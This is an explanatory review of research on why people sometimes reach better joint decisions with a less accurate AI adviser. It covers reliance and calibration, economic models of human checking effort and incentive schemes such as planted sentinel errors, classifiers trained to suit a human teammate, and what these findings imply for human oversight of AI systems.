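# Why people sometimes work better with a less accurate AI, and what follows for keeping future AI systems safe

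## What the claim says and how to test it

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system work on the same task. Most often the AI gives a recommendation and the person makes the final decision, as when a doctor looks at a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it or a recruiter reads applications next to a model's ranking. Several studies have reported that people got better results with an AI that was less accurate, or weaker at the task, than the best one available. These results are exceptions to the assumption that better advice will produce better decisions, which developers generally make when they try to get AI advisers to be right as often as possible on their own.

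*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) compares the idea to tennis, where the best-ranked player need not be the best doubles partner. Researchers disagree about whether the claim holds for real advisers, and for how long it can hold as AI improves. The answer also matters for safety. People who check AI systems for harmful behaviour often do so with an AI's help, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out that such oversight still ultimately depends on human judgement. If a more accurate AI leaves people worse at catching its remaining errors, the weaker human check offsets some of the gain in accuracy.

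### What "less accurate" has meant

In the plainest sense, a less accurate AI has lower solo accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right when it decides alone. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes the claim in this sense, reporting that professional recruiters assessed applications more accurately with lower-quality AI.

Bansal and colleagues considered a user who accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI's confidence is high and otherwise ignores it and decides alone. The AI's mistakes on low-confidence cases do no harm because this user never acts on them. A developer can therefore improve the combined results of the user and the AI by removing mistakes from the cases where the user relies on the AI, even if the AI makes more mistakes elsewhere and the total rises.

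Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, changed only the confidence that the AI displayed with its answers. The advice was right about 80% of the time in both versions, but one version showed more confidence than that record justified, so it was less accurate than the other only in the confidence it showed.

In chess, strength of play corresponds to accuracy. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) put a strong program (the senior) and a weak one (the junior) on the same team, with a coin flip deciding which of them made each move. Seniors designed to work with the junior lost most of their ordinary games against Leela, a leading engine, but beat it when both had weak partners. This advantage disappeared when the weak program itself played the senior's role, so weakness alone did not explain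 the result.

Games about cooperation may have no right answer by which to judge the AI's accuracy. "Less accurate" then more broadly includes imperfect social behavior. For example, an AI partner might repay cooperation and retaliate after a betrayal roughly as people do, rather than follow a flawless or always generous rule.

Evidence for one of these meanings does not necessarily support another. For instance, a trial of an adviser with exaggerated confidence does not show whether an adviser that gives more wrong answers would help anyone.

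### What "cooperate better" has meant

Most studies of advisers measure joint accuracy, the share of cases in which the person and AI together reach the right final decision. A study may then compare joint accuracy between two advisers, or compare it with the person's accuracy when working alone.

Complementarity is a stricter standard, met only when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. If a person gets 80% of cases right and an AI gets 85%, a joint score of 88% meets the standard. A joint score of 83% does not, although the AI has still helped the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of many experiments. It calls a joint result "synergy" if it beats both the person and the AI, and "augmentation" if it beats the person. On average, it found augmentation without synergy. Researchers dispute how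 best to define complementarity, though *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) follows common practice in treating it as a yes-or-no property.

Some studies count it as success when people follow the AI's advice more often, but this measure can mislead. When the AI is right more often than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more will tend to raise team accuracy, even if the person has become no better at telling good advice from bad. For this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns against using team accuracy alone to diagnose how people rely on an AI.

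In game experiments, "cooperate" is literally one of the moves, and researchers count how often people choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Under the payoffs in *When Trust Collides* (2025), two cooperators earn 3 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Participants played 50 rounds against each of three partners and were told something different about who or what each partner was. The expected difficulty is people's attitude to machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes from earlier work that people often respond less favourably to machines than to other people. Cooperating more in such a game does not make a person better at catching an AI's mistakes.

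### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards a system, such as a driver's belief that her navigation app is generally good. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, such as turning left because the app recommended it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) stresses that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A driver in a hurry may follow an app she distrusts, and a driver confident in her own judgment may ignore one she trusts. Agreement with the AI does not prove reliance, because the person might have given the same answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore looks at cases in which the AI's answer differs from the person's own.

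Overreliance is following wrong advice, as when a trivia team gives up its correct answer for the AI's incorrect one, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning. Underreliance can be common. Across the ten datasets analysed in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and was correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these behaviours and found that researchers have not agreed on common measures.

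Some of the disagreement is about whether to judge a person's reliance on an AI by its outcome or by the strategy behind it. If an AI adviser is right 95% of the time and a user follows its advice on one of the rare occasions when it is wrong, the outcome is overreliance, but following the advice may still have been a sensible strategy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes the two as outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance.

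An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia match in which an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. That miss is compatible with good calibration, because one in ten answers given with that confidence should be wrong. But across many questions where people and AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AI's stated confidence did hardly better than chance, which is more informative than a single miss. Writers on automation also use the term "calibrated trust", an idea that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) credits to Lee and See (2004), to mean that a person's trust in a system matches what it can do.

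An AI's confidence can be well calibrated without helping users tell which answers to doubt. An AI that is right in 70% of cases and always displays 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it shows the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. It lacks what Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which confidence is higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

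### Splitting joint accuracy in two

Any set of cases divides into those the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Write *a* for solo accuracy. Write *q1* for the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and *q0* for the correction rate, which is how often the final decision is right when the AI is wrong. (The two *q* symbols follow Shi and colleagues.) Joint accuracy is then

joint accuracy = *a* · *q1* + (1 − *a*) · *q0*

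This is arithmetic and holds whatever the person is thinking, but it shows why a study needs both rates. In a two-option task, someone who rejects every recommendation has a perfect correction rate but also makes every correct answer wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore requires measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

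An invented example with 2,000 cases shows how a less accurate adviser can lead to better decisions. Suppose the adviser is right in 75% of cases, and the person using it decides correctly in 95% of the cases it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The person is then right in 1,425 of the adviser's 1,500 correct cases and 300 of its 500 wrong ones, for a total of 1,725 correct decisions, or 86.3%.

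Now suppose the adviser is right in 85% of cases, and the person checks very little because of its good record. Accuracy when the AI is right rises to 97%, but the correction rate drops to 10%. The pair keeps 1,649 of 1,700 correct answers and corrects 30 of 300 errors, for a total of 1,679, or 84.0%, which is lower than the total with the less accurate adviser.

The reversal happens only if the correction rate falls far enough. The pair with the better adviser matches the other pair when it corrects 76 of 300 errors, so it does better once its correction rate exceeds about 25%. A modest loss of vigilance would not be enough to cause the reversal.

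The identity also shows the effect of the AI's accuracy alone. If the person had kept the original rates (95% and 60%) with the more accurate AI, the pair would have scored 89.8%. As long as people are right more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, raising the AI's accuracy with both rates fixed raises the pair's accuracy. A pair with a less accurate AI can therefore score higher only if at least one of the rates differs between the two pairs, so a study that reports a reversal should show which rate changed and why.

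The correction rate may fall because people put in less effort, meaning they spend less time and attention judging a case independently of the AI. It can also fall with effort unchanged, if the better AI has stopped making the obvious mistakes and its remaining errors are ones that people would make too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) formally analyzes this overlap between human and AI errors and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot guarantee complementarity.

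People may also do better with a less accurate AI because it differs from the more accurate one in some other way, such as how well it flags its errors. Li and Steyvers asked people to pick the most common colour among moving dots. People reached 78% accuracy with an AI that was right 55% of the time and flagged its errors almost perfectly, but only 67% to 73% with three AIs that were right 66% of the time and flagged errors less well. They also reached 78% with another 66% AI whose flags were as good as those of the 55% AI. The better flags therefore explain the advantage, and the lower accuracy brought no benefit of its own.

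### The limit on the claim

Anyone who receives advice can follow all of it. Then *q1* is 100%, *q0* is zero, and joint accuracy equals the AI's solo accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that gets seven out of ten decisions right. A person who accepts all its recommendations also gets seven right.

A weaker adviser may thus beat a stronger one in a comparison of pairs and still fall short of the stronger AI working alone. For the weaker adviser to give the best available result, its pair must score higher than the better AI's solo accuracy, here called *b*. (It must beat the unaided person too, but that is usually the easier test.) In symbols, *a* · *q1* + (1 − *a*) · *q0* must exceed *b*, so the correction rate must satisfy

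*q0* > (*b* − *a* · *q1*) / (1 − *a*)

The invented pair narrowly passes, making 1,725 correct decisions while the 85% AI alone makes 1,700. A small improvement in that AI would erase the pair's lead. The table keeps the weaker adviser's accuracy at 75% and the person's accuracy when that adviser is right at 95%.

| Solo accuracy of the better AI | Correction rate the weaker adviser's pair must exceed |
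|---|---|
| 80% | 35% |
| 85% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | no rate is high enough |

Improving both advisers together does not remove the problem. If their accuracy rises to 85% and 95%, still ten points apart, the required correction rate rises from 55% to 95%. The weaker adviser now makes fewer errors for the person to correct, while each needless rejection of a correct answer lowers accuracy by as much as before.

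The same constraint applies to any person-AI pair trying to be more accurate than the AI alone. The errors the person repairs, (1 − *a*) · *q0*, must outnumber the correct answers the person spoils, *a* · (1 − *q1*). For two-option decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues express this as a minimum share of recommendations the person must follow. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person who overrides 60% of its advice can at best repair all three errors in every ten decisions while spoiling three correct answers, which leaves accuracy unchanged. To gain anything, the person has to accept more than 40% of the recommendations. With a 90% AI, the person has to accept more than 80%. Accepting the right proportion is not enough, because a person who accepts 70% of a 70% AI's advice at random should expect to be right only 58% of the time.

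Li and Steyvers find a related limit in their theoretical model. When a person's own judgement is no better than chance, they should always defer to the AI, so the most accurate AI always gives the best result. The pooled experiments are consistent with this. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the human-AI pairs in Vaccaro and colleagues' data did better than the person alone when the person was the better partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

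The limit matters less where nobody may use the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues note that the law can forbid full automation, and an organisation bound by such a law has to compare one human-AI pair with another. The claim also treats all errors as equally serious, which people who oversee AI systems may have reason to reject. In the example of 2,000 cases, if the pair with the 85% adviser corrects 30% of the adviser's errors, it makes 1,739 correct decisions, against 1,725 for the other pair. But it lets 210 of the AI's errors through, against 200 for the pair with the weaker adviser. If missing an AI error does more damage than rejecting correct advice, the more accurate pair may still be the worse safeguard.

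## Economic models of why people stop checking a good adviser

Economic models treat checking an AI's advice as work that people do when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. The better the adviser, the less often a check changes the decision, so even someone who reasons perfectly will check less. Several economists have described conditions under which this drop in checking reduces accuracy more than the better AI improves it, and their models differ on who bears the loss.

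### A recruiter, a score and the cost of looking

Dell'Acqua preceded his trial with recruiters by a model of one. In the model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and the recruiter must hire or reject. An AI supplies a score *s* between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates follow the first density below, and those of bad candidates follow the second, its mirror image:

good: *k* · *s*^(*k* − 1)

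bad: *k* · (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the AI's precision. At *k* = 1 both densities are flat, so the score carries no information. As *k* grows, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0.

The recruiter knows *k* and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a share *p* of all candidates is good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good (the posterior) is

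posterior = *p* · *s*^(*k* − 1) / [*p* · *s*^(*k* − 1) + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1)]

She can now decide from that number alone, which takes no effort, or study the application and learn the truth for certain. Studying takes effort that lowers her payoff by *C*, where *C* is between 0 and ½. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so studying yields 1 − *C*. She therefore studies a case only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the score.

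Suppose half the candidates are good, *C* is 0.2 and a candidate scores 0.7. If the score comes from an AI with *k* = 2, the posterior probability that the candidate is good is 70%, and the recruiter studies the application. If it comes from an AI with *k* = 4, the posterior is 93%, and she hires without looking. In such cases she will be wrong 7% of the time with the more accurate AI and never with the less accurate one.

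To get the result over all cases, take an AI that recommends hiring whenever the score exceeds ½. Its solo accuracy is 1 − (½)^*k*. The recruiter skips the study when the score is below a cutoff *t* or above 1 − *t*, where *t* solves (*t* / (1 − *t*))^(*k* − 1) = *C* / (1 − *C*). Joint accuracy is then 1 − *t*^*k*. With even odds and *C* = 0.2 this gives:

| Precision (*k*) | AI's solo accuracy | Cases the recruiter studies | Correction rate | Joint accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
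|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 84% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 76% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 64% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, joint accuracy falls to a low of about 95.6%, when the AI is right about 80% of the time, and then rises again. Dell'Acqua's proof uses only the two ends of this curve. Decisions are perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter studies everything, and with a perfect AI, because she has nothing to correct. With any AI in between, she will sometimes accept a mistake.

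### What the U shape depends on

The first row of the table depends heavily on the assumption that effort brings certainty. Under this assumption, the recruiter never errs when she works alone, so any imperfect AI can only make her decisions worse. Dell'Acqua chose it to keep the math simple and notes that the curve would look like a J if the recruiter could make an effort and still err.

Suppose that studying an application gives the right answer 90% of the time and still lowers the person's payoff by 0.2. Joint accuracy is then 90% with the useless AI, 86.7% with the 65% AI, 87.0% with the 75% AI, 89.6% with the 82% AI and 95.9% with the 94% AI. Joint accuracy still dips, but only with AIs that are less accurate than the person using them, and the strongest AI is now the best partner by 5.9 percentage points.

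The AI's effect on checking also depends on the even odds that a candidate is good. If only 5% of candidates were good, a recruiter with no AI would reject everyone unread and be right 95% of the time. Giving her a score with *k* = 2 would prompt her to study most of the candidates who score above about 0.83, and joint accuracy would rise to 96.6%. So when people are looking for something rare, an AI can increase checking rather than reduce it.

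The values in the last column of the table increase from top to bottom, and would do so for any *C*. A more precise score gives the recruiter better information, which she can use as she likes, so it never leaves her worse off by her own standards. The drop in accuracy hurts her employer, who wants correct decisions and is unaffected by her effort. An employer who had to reimburse her in full for that effort would weigh it against accuracy as she does, and would also choose the most precise AI. In this model, the recruiter and her employer have a conflict of interest, and neither is careless or confused.

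Dell'Acqua's second theorem concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to think an AI less accurate than it is. A recruiter who underrates the AI studies cases where she would otherwise have accepted its recommendation unchecked. Since studying a case always reveals the truth in the model, joint accuracy can only go up. If she mistakes the 94% AI for the 75% one, she studies 41% of cases instead of 12%, and joint accuracy rises from 97.8% to 99.8%.

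That theorem also depends on perfect effort, as he notes, so it leaves out people who overrate their own judgement and override a more accurate AI. If study gives the right answer only 90% of the time, the same mistake still raises joint accuracy slightly, from 95.9% to 96.9%. But a recruiter who mistakes the 94% AI for the 65% one gets 94.9%, and one who thinks it worthless gets 90%, which is worse than the AI would do alone. Some distrust helps because it makes her check more when the effort, which she bears herself, would otherwise put her off, but too much makes her reject good advice.

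### Choosing a weaker AI on purpose

An employer who expects people to stop checking a good AI might choose the AI with that in mind. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled that choice in 2020, together with the choice of who gets the final say. In some cases a better AI is bad for the firm. Who gets the final say matters because employees with the authority to decide work harder to gather the information they need. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) reports Athey's conclusion that an organisation may want to leave a person in charge even when the AI would decide better, because being in charge makes people pay attention.

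Their model yields four kinds of AI, two of which apply when the AI has the final say. "Replacement AI" is good enough to need no human effort, though training it that well may cost too much. "Unreliable AI" makes bad decisions often enough that the people around it keep watching for them. A third kind, "augmentation AI", applies when a person has the final say, and is good but not so good that the person stops trying.

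The fourth kind, "antagonistic AI", keeps people working by recommending things they do not want. Stanford HAI gives Athey's example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An AI trained on their past decisions would reproduce the bias and keep them content. An unbiased AI would annoy them, and they would read every application to argue for their favourites. The managers would then work harder, but to defend the bias the firm wanted to remove. If the firm let the AI overrule them, they would lose the motivation to work at all.

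Lower accuracy prompts effort only with unreliable AI, whose errors give people something to catch. Antagonistic AI prompts effort through disagreement, and may be more accurate than the alternative. The managers also show that effort and accuracy do not always go together, as they do for Dell'Acqua's recruiter, who wants the same things as her employer except that she would rather avoid the work.

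### The price of checking when errors are rare

A firm could also keep the better AI and pay people to check it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what this would cost and found what they call the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. So even when a person and a strong AI together would produce the best work, a firm may rationally hold back from adopting advanced AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

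The mechanism is easiest to see in the simplest case. Suppose a worker can submit the AI's output as it stands or check it first, and that checking never spoils a correct answer. Let catching a share *q0* of the AI's errors cost the worker *q0*²/2 in effort, so that catching 80% costs 0.32. The employer cannot see effort and pays an amount *R* for every correct answer. Extra effort earns the worker something only when the AI is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − *a* of cases. The worker will therefore raise *q0* until it equals (1 − *a*) · *R*, and the employer who wants a given correction rate must offer

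*R* = *q0* / (1 − *a*)

To get a correction rate of 80%, the required pay per correct answer is 3.2 if the AI is right 75% of the time, 16 if it is right 95% of the time, and 80 if it is right 99% of the time. In the last case the worker earns about 250 times what the effort costs, and almost all of that pay is for answers the AI got right unaided. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in investment projects where people and AI split the tasks. A better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so firms have to pay more to make shirking unattractive.

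Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result from this simple scheme to other pay schemes. When pay is linear in the number of correct answers, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *a*). For any scheme that bases pay only on which answers were correct, including spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, they derive a weaker bound that grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − *a*). For workers who value each pound equally, cutting the AI's errors from 5% to 1% multiplies the first bound by five and the second by about one and a half. Both bounds grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, which they call incentive collapse.

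This result depends partly on the assumption that pay can never be negative, so the employer cannot fine a worker for missing an error. With the 99% AI, a fine of 80 per missed error would motivate the same effort, and the worker would accept it for a base pay of about 0.48 per task. But a single missed error would then cost the worker more than the pay for 160 tasks, and few people would sign such a contract.

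The other condition, used in the proof of the general bound, is that one payment rule must sustain effort at every level of AI accuracy. An employer who can tailor the rule to the AI can avoid the bound. Over 10,000 tasks, a worker who accepts every answer from an AI that is 99% accurate leaves about 100 errors, while one who catches 80% of those errors leaves about 20. The employer can pay a lump sum only if fewer than 30 errors remain, and the sum need not be much larger than the cost of the effort. But the employer must know the right answer to all 10,000 tasks, and the batch has to grow as the AI improves.

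Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that needs far fewer known answers. The employer plants errors in a small share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and the effort cost above, a bonus of 16 sustains an 80% correction rate whether the AI is right 75% or 99.9% of the time. The expected bonus is 0.64 per task. Ordinary spot checks do not achieve this, because the AI is right on most of the tasks they sample and the worker has nothing to find.

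Planted errors thus give workers the same incentives as a weaker AI would, without letting the weaker AI's mistakes into the final product. The scheme fails if workers can tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine mistakes that people have corrected in the past, which workers could recognise only by doing the check. In tests on survey and protein data, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80%. The tests used the model's own formula for workers' effort, so we don't yet know whether real reviewers, including any paid to check AI output as a safety measure, would respond the same way.

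Bastani and Cachon also suggest making the errors easier to locate. According to Wharton's summary, organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks. If the worker can't tell where the errors are likely to be, they have to check all 1,000 tasks, and under the simple pay scheme an 80% correction rate costs the employer nearly 16,000. If all 50 errors fall among 100 tasks that the worker can recognise beforehand, they only have to check those 100. Because half of those tasks contain an error, a reward of 1.6 per correct answer is enough to get the same correction rate, and the employer pays 144 in total. In both cases, the AI is equally accurate on its own and ten errors remain in the final work.

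This makes people who know where an AI tends to fail especially valuable. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls this knowledge a third skill, alongside reviewing an AI's output and fixing it. A radiologist with this skill can leave some conditions to the AI and read the scans for others herself.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models the case without any such warning. The AI either helps fully or not at all, and the worker must choose how much effort to make before finding out which. If the AI becomes more useful when it works, the worker chooses to make less effort and so gets less done when it fails, which can cancel the gain from the improved AI.

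### Deferring to an AI that is more likely to be wrong

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, build the person's own fallibility into the decision. A person gains γ for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one. She can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability P_AI, or spend effort λ on solving the case herself, in which case she is right with probability P_H. Comparing the expected payoffs, she accepts the AI's answer when

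P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Dell'Acqua's recruiter is the special case in which P_H is 1 and λ / (γ + β) is *C*.

Suppose a correct decision earns 10, a wrong one costs 10 and working the case out costs 2. The last term is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 85% of the time on her own defers to any AI that is at least 75% likely to be right. If the AI is 78% likely to be right, she expects 5.6 from accepting its answer and 5.0 from working the case out herself, so she accepts it and gives up seven percentage points of accuracy. She knows all the probabilities and has made no mistake. Doubling the stakes would raise her threshold to 80%.

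The rule also shows when a weaker AI could help. If this AI were only 70% likely to be right, she would do the work herself, and accuracy on these cases would rise from 78% to 85%. A better AI can reduce accuracy in this way only if its chance of being right is between 75% and 85%. The width of that range equals the cost of effort relative to the stakes. Above 85%, the AI is more accurate than she is, so deferring improves accuracy as well as saving effort.

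Holstein and colleagues propose closing the gap with a bonus for correctly solving a case independently. A bonus of λ / P_H, or about 2.35 in the example, makes the person indifferent exactly when she and the AI are equally likely to be right.

They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and roughly how confident it was, then chose whether to accept the suggestion or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third earned 3p, plus another 6p if they had classified it themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The maximum in every group was £1.80.

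| Payment | Share of AI answers accepted outright | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly affected how much people relied on the AI but hardly affected accuracy. Paying for independence on every case also led some people to game the bonus. In that group, people chose to solve the case themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, against 17% without a bonus. Some of this was presumably honest agreement, but several participants said they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus worked best, as intended, on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%.

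Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point overall gain from the targeted bonus was highly significant, but this is questionable. They give a standardised difference of 0.09, which would normally be indistinguishable from chance between two groups of 60 people, so the result probably depends heavily on how the analysis weighted participants. The targeted group also worked more slowly. Multiplying its average accuracy by the average number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the group without a bonus. If speed matters, the extra thinking may not have been worthwhile. The experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it provides evidence about whether incentives drive reliance, but not about whether a weaker AI would have helped.

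### How much hangs on beliefs and on the cost of effort

In all these models except the one with algorithm aversion, people know how accurate the AI is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), the result depends on whether they do. A worker divides limited time among many projects, and a better AI lets the worker spend less time on each and finish more of them. Total output rises with the AI's capability as long as the worker judges that capability correctly. A worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. A worker who underrates it still gains from a better AI, but more slowly.

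This result can be reconciled with Dell'Acqua's model, in which the recruiter judges the AI perfectly and still makes worse decisions. Qi and Wang count everything the worker gets done, including the projects that fill the time saved, while Dell'Acqua counts the accuracy of each decision and gives the employer no benefit from the recruiter's spare time. A company with a backlog of work may care more about the first measure. For a hospital, or for anyone checking an AI system for dangerous behaviour, faster work elsewhere does not make up for a missed error.

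Distrust improves decisions in Dell'Acqua's model but reduces output in Qi and Wang's. In Qi and Wang's model it can still raise the firm's profit, because the firm pays to run the AI on every project and a sceptical worker takes on fewer projects. Correcting workers' beliefs is therefore most valuable when they overestimate the AI.

These models can show that a better adviser may lead to worse decisions even when nobody is lazy or irrational. They cannot show how often this happens, because that depends on the cost of effort, *C*, which nobody observes directly. When *C* is 0.2, the recruiter's accuracy drops by as much as 4.4 points. When *C* is 0.05, the curve has the same shape but never falls below 99.3%, so an employer would be unlikely to notice the drop. Professional pride, fear of blame and curiosity would all lower the effective cost, and fatigue would raise it.

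People behave only partly as the theory predicts. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction is confident, as the recruiter does when the posterior is close to 0 or 1. But unlike a perfectly rational recruiter, they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions on those uncertain cases then added almost no further benefit.

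## Theory and simulation of building a model for the team

Economists mostly take the AI as given and ask how much effort the person will make. Computer scientists have also asked which AI a developer should build if they know how people use advice. Sometimes the best choice is an AI that is less accurate on its own. Much of this work relies on proofs and simulated users, so its results hold only as far as real people behave like the simulated ones.

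### Training for the advice a person will accept

The user that Bansal and colleagues simulate chooses between accepting the AI's answer and solving the case alone by the same rule as in Holstein and colleagues' model. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving a case costs λ in effort. The person has the same chance P_H of being right on every case they solve, and takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. Let *p* be the probability that the AI gave to the answer that is in fact correct. The expected team utility of a case is

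if the person accepts: (1 + β) · *p* − β

if the person solves it: (1 + β) · P_H − β − λ

The second line does not contain *p*, which is why the AI's mistakes on those cases do no harm.

In an invented example, the less accurate of two classifiers gives the team a higher average payoff. Suppose there are four equally large groups of cases, the person never errs, β is 1 and λ is 0.5. The first classifier is right about all four groups but has low confidence on two. The person solves those two and accepts its answers on the rest, for an average payoff of 0.75. The second classifier is right with high confidence on three groups and wrong with low confidence on the fourth. On its own it is only 75% accurate, but the person has just one group to solve, so the average payoff rises to 0.875. Every final decision is correct with either classifier, so the gain comes entirely from saving the person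 effort.

Developers usually train classifiers with log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues replaced it with the negative of expected team utility. This loss is flat wherever the person would solve the case alone, so training there has no direction in which to improve the model. Models that started from random settings had low confidence in almost every case, and training did not raise it. The researchers therefore trained a model with log loss first, then retrained it with the new loss.

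They tested this on four real datasets and two artificial ones, again with a person who never errs, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. The table gives the results for linear models. "Realised payoff" counts whether each accepted answer was actually right or wrong.

| Dataset | Solo accuracy before | Solo accuracy after | Change in expected utility | Change in realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% | 48.2% | +0.013 | −0.075 |
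| Credit risk (German) | 75.4% | 73.9% | 0 | −0.019 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% | 87.7% | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | 49.9% | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Moons (artificial) | 88.5% | 86.5% | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 85.8% | 69.3% | +0.102 | +0.061 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets, but the realised payoff fell on all four real ones. Small neural networks showed the same pattern on the real data. On the FICO data, the retrained model had low confidence on every case, so the person solved them all and earned 0.5 per case, the same as with no AI. With the original model, the person earned 0.575.

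The two measures disagree because the formula for expected utility depends on the AI's confidence as well as on whether it is right. Suppose the AI is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. Accepting its answers earns 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 from solving the cases. But the formula gives 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, which averages 0.36. If the same AI reported 100% confidence, the average would be 0.6. Bansal and colleagues present expected utility as a measure that encourages calibrated confidence, but by this arithmetic it favours exaggerated confidence.

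They also searched exhaustively through linear models on simplified two-feature data, and the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest realised payoff, they found models that beat the log-loss model on four of six datasets, though the gain on real data never exceeded 0.007. So a less accurate model can be the better teammate, but the experiments provide little evidence that this matters much in practice.

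No people took part, and the work makes strong assumptions about how they behave. Real people find some cases harder than others, and may need advice on the cases where the AI has been made less accurate. The assumed user also never questions a confident recommendation, and so corrects none of the AI's confident errors. Bansal and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous in real settings, where a model with a good record may fail in unexpected ways.

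### Updates that undo what users have learned

People can also learn where an AI fails by working with it, and that knowledge may be worth more than a few points of accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about them.

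To test the idea, the researchers hired online workers to play a game sorting 150 boxes as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so players could learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, but not how to judge the boxes themselves.

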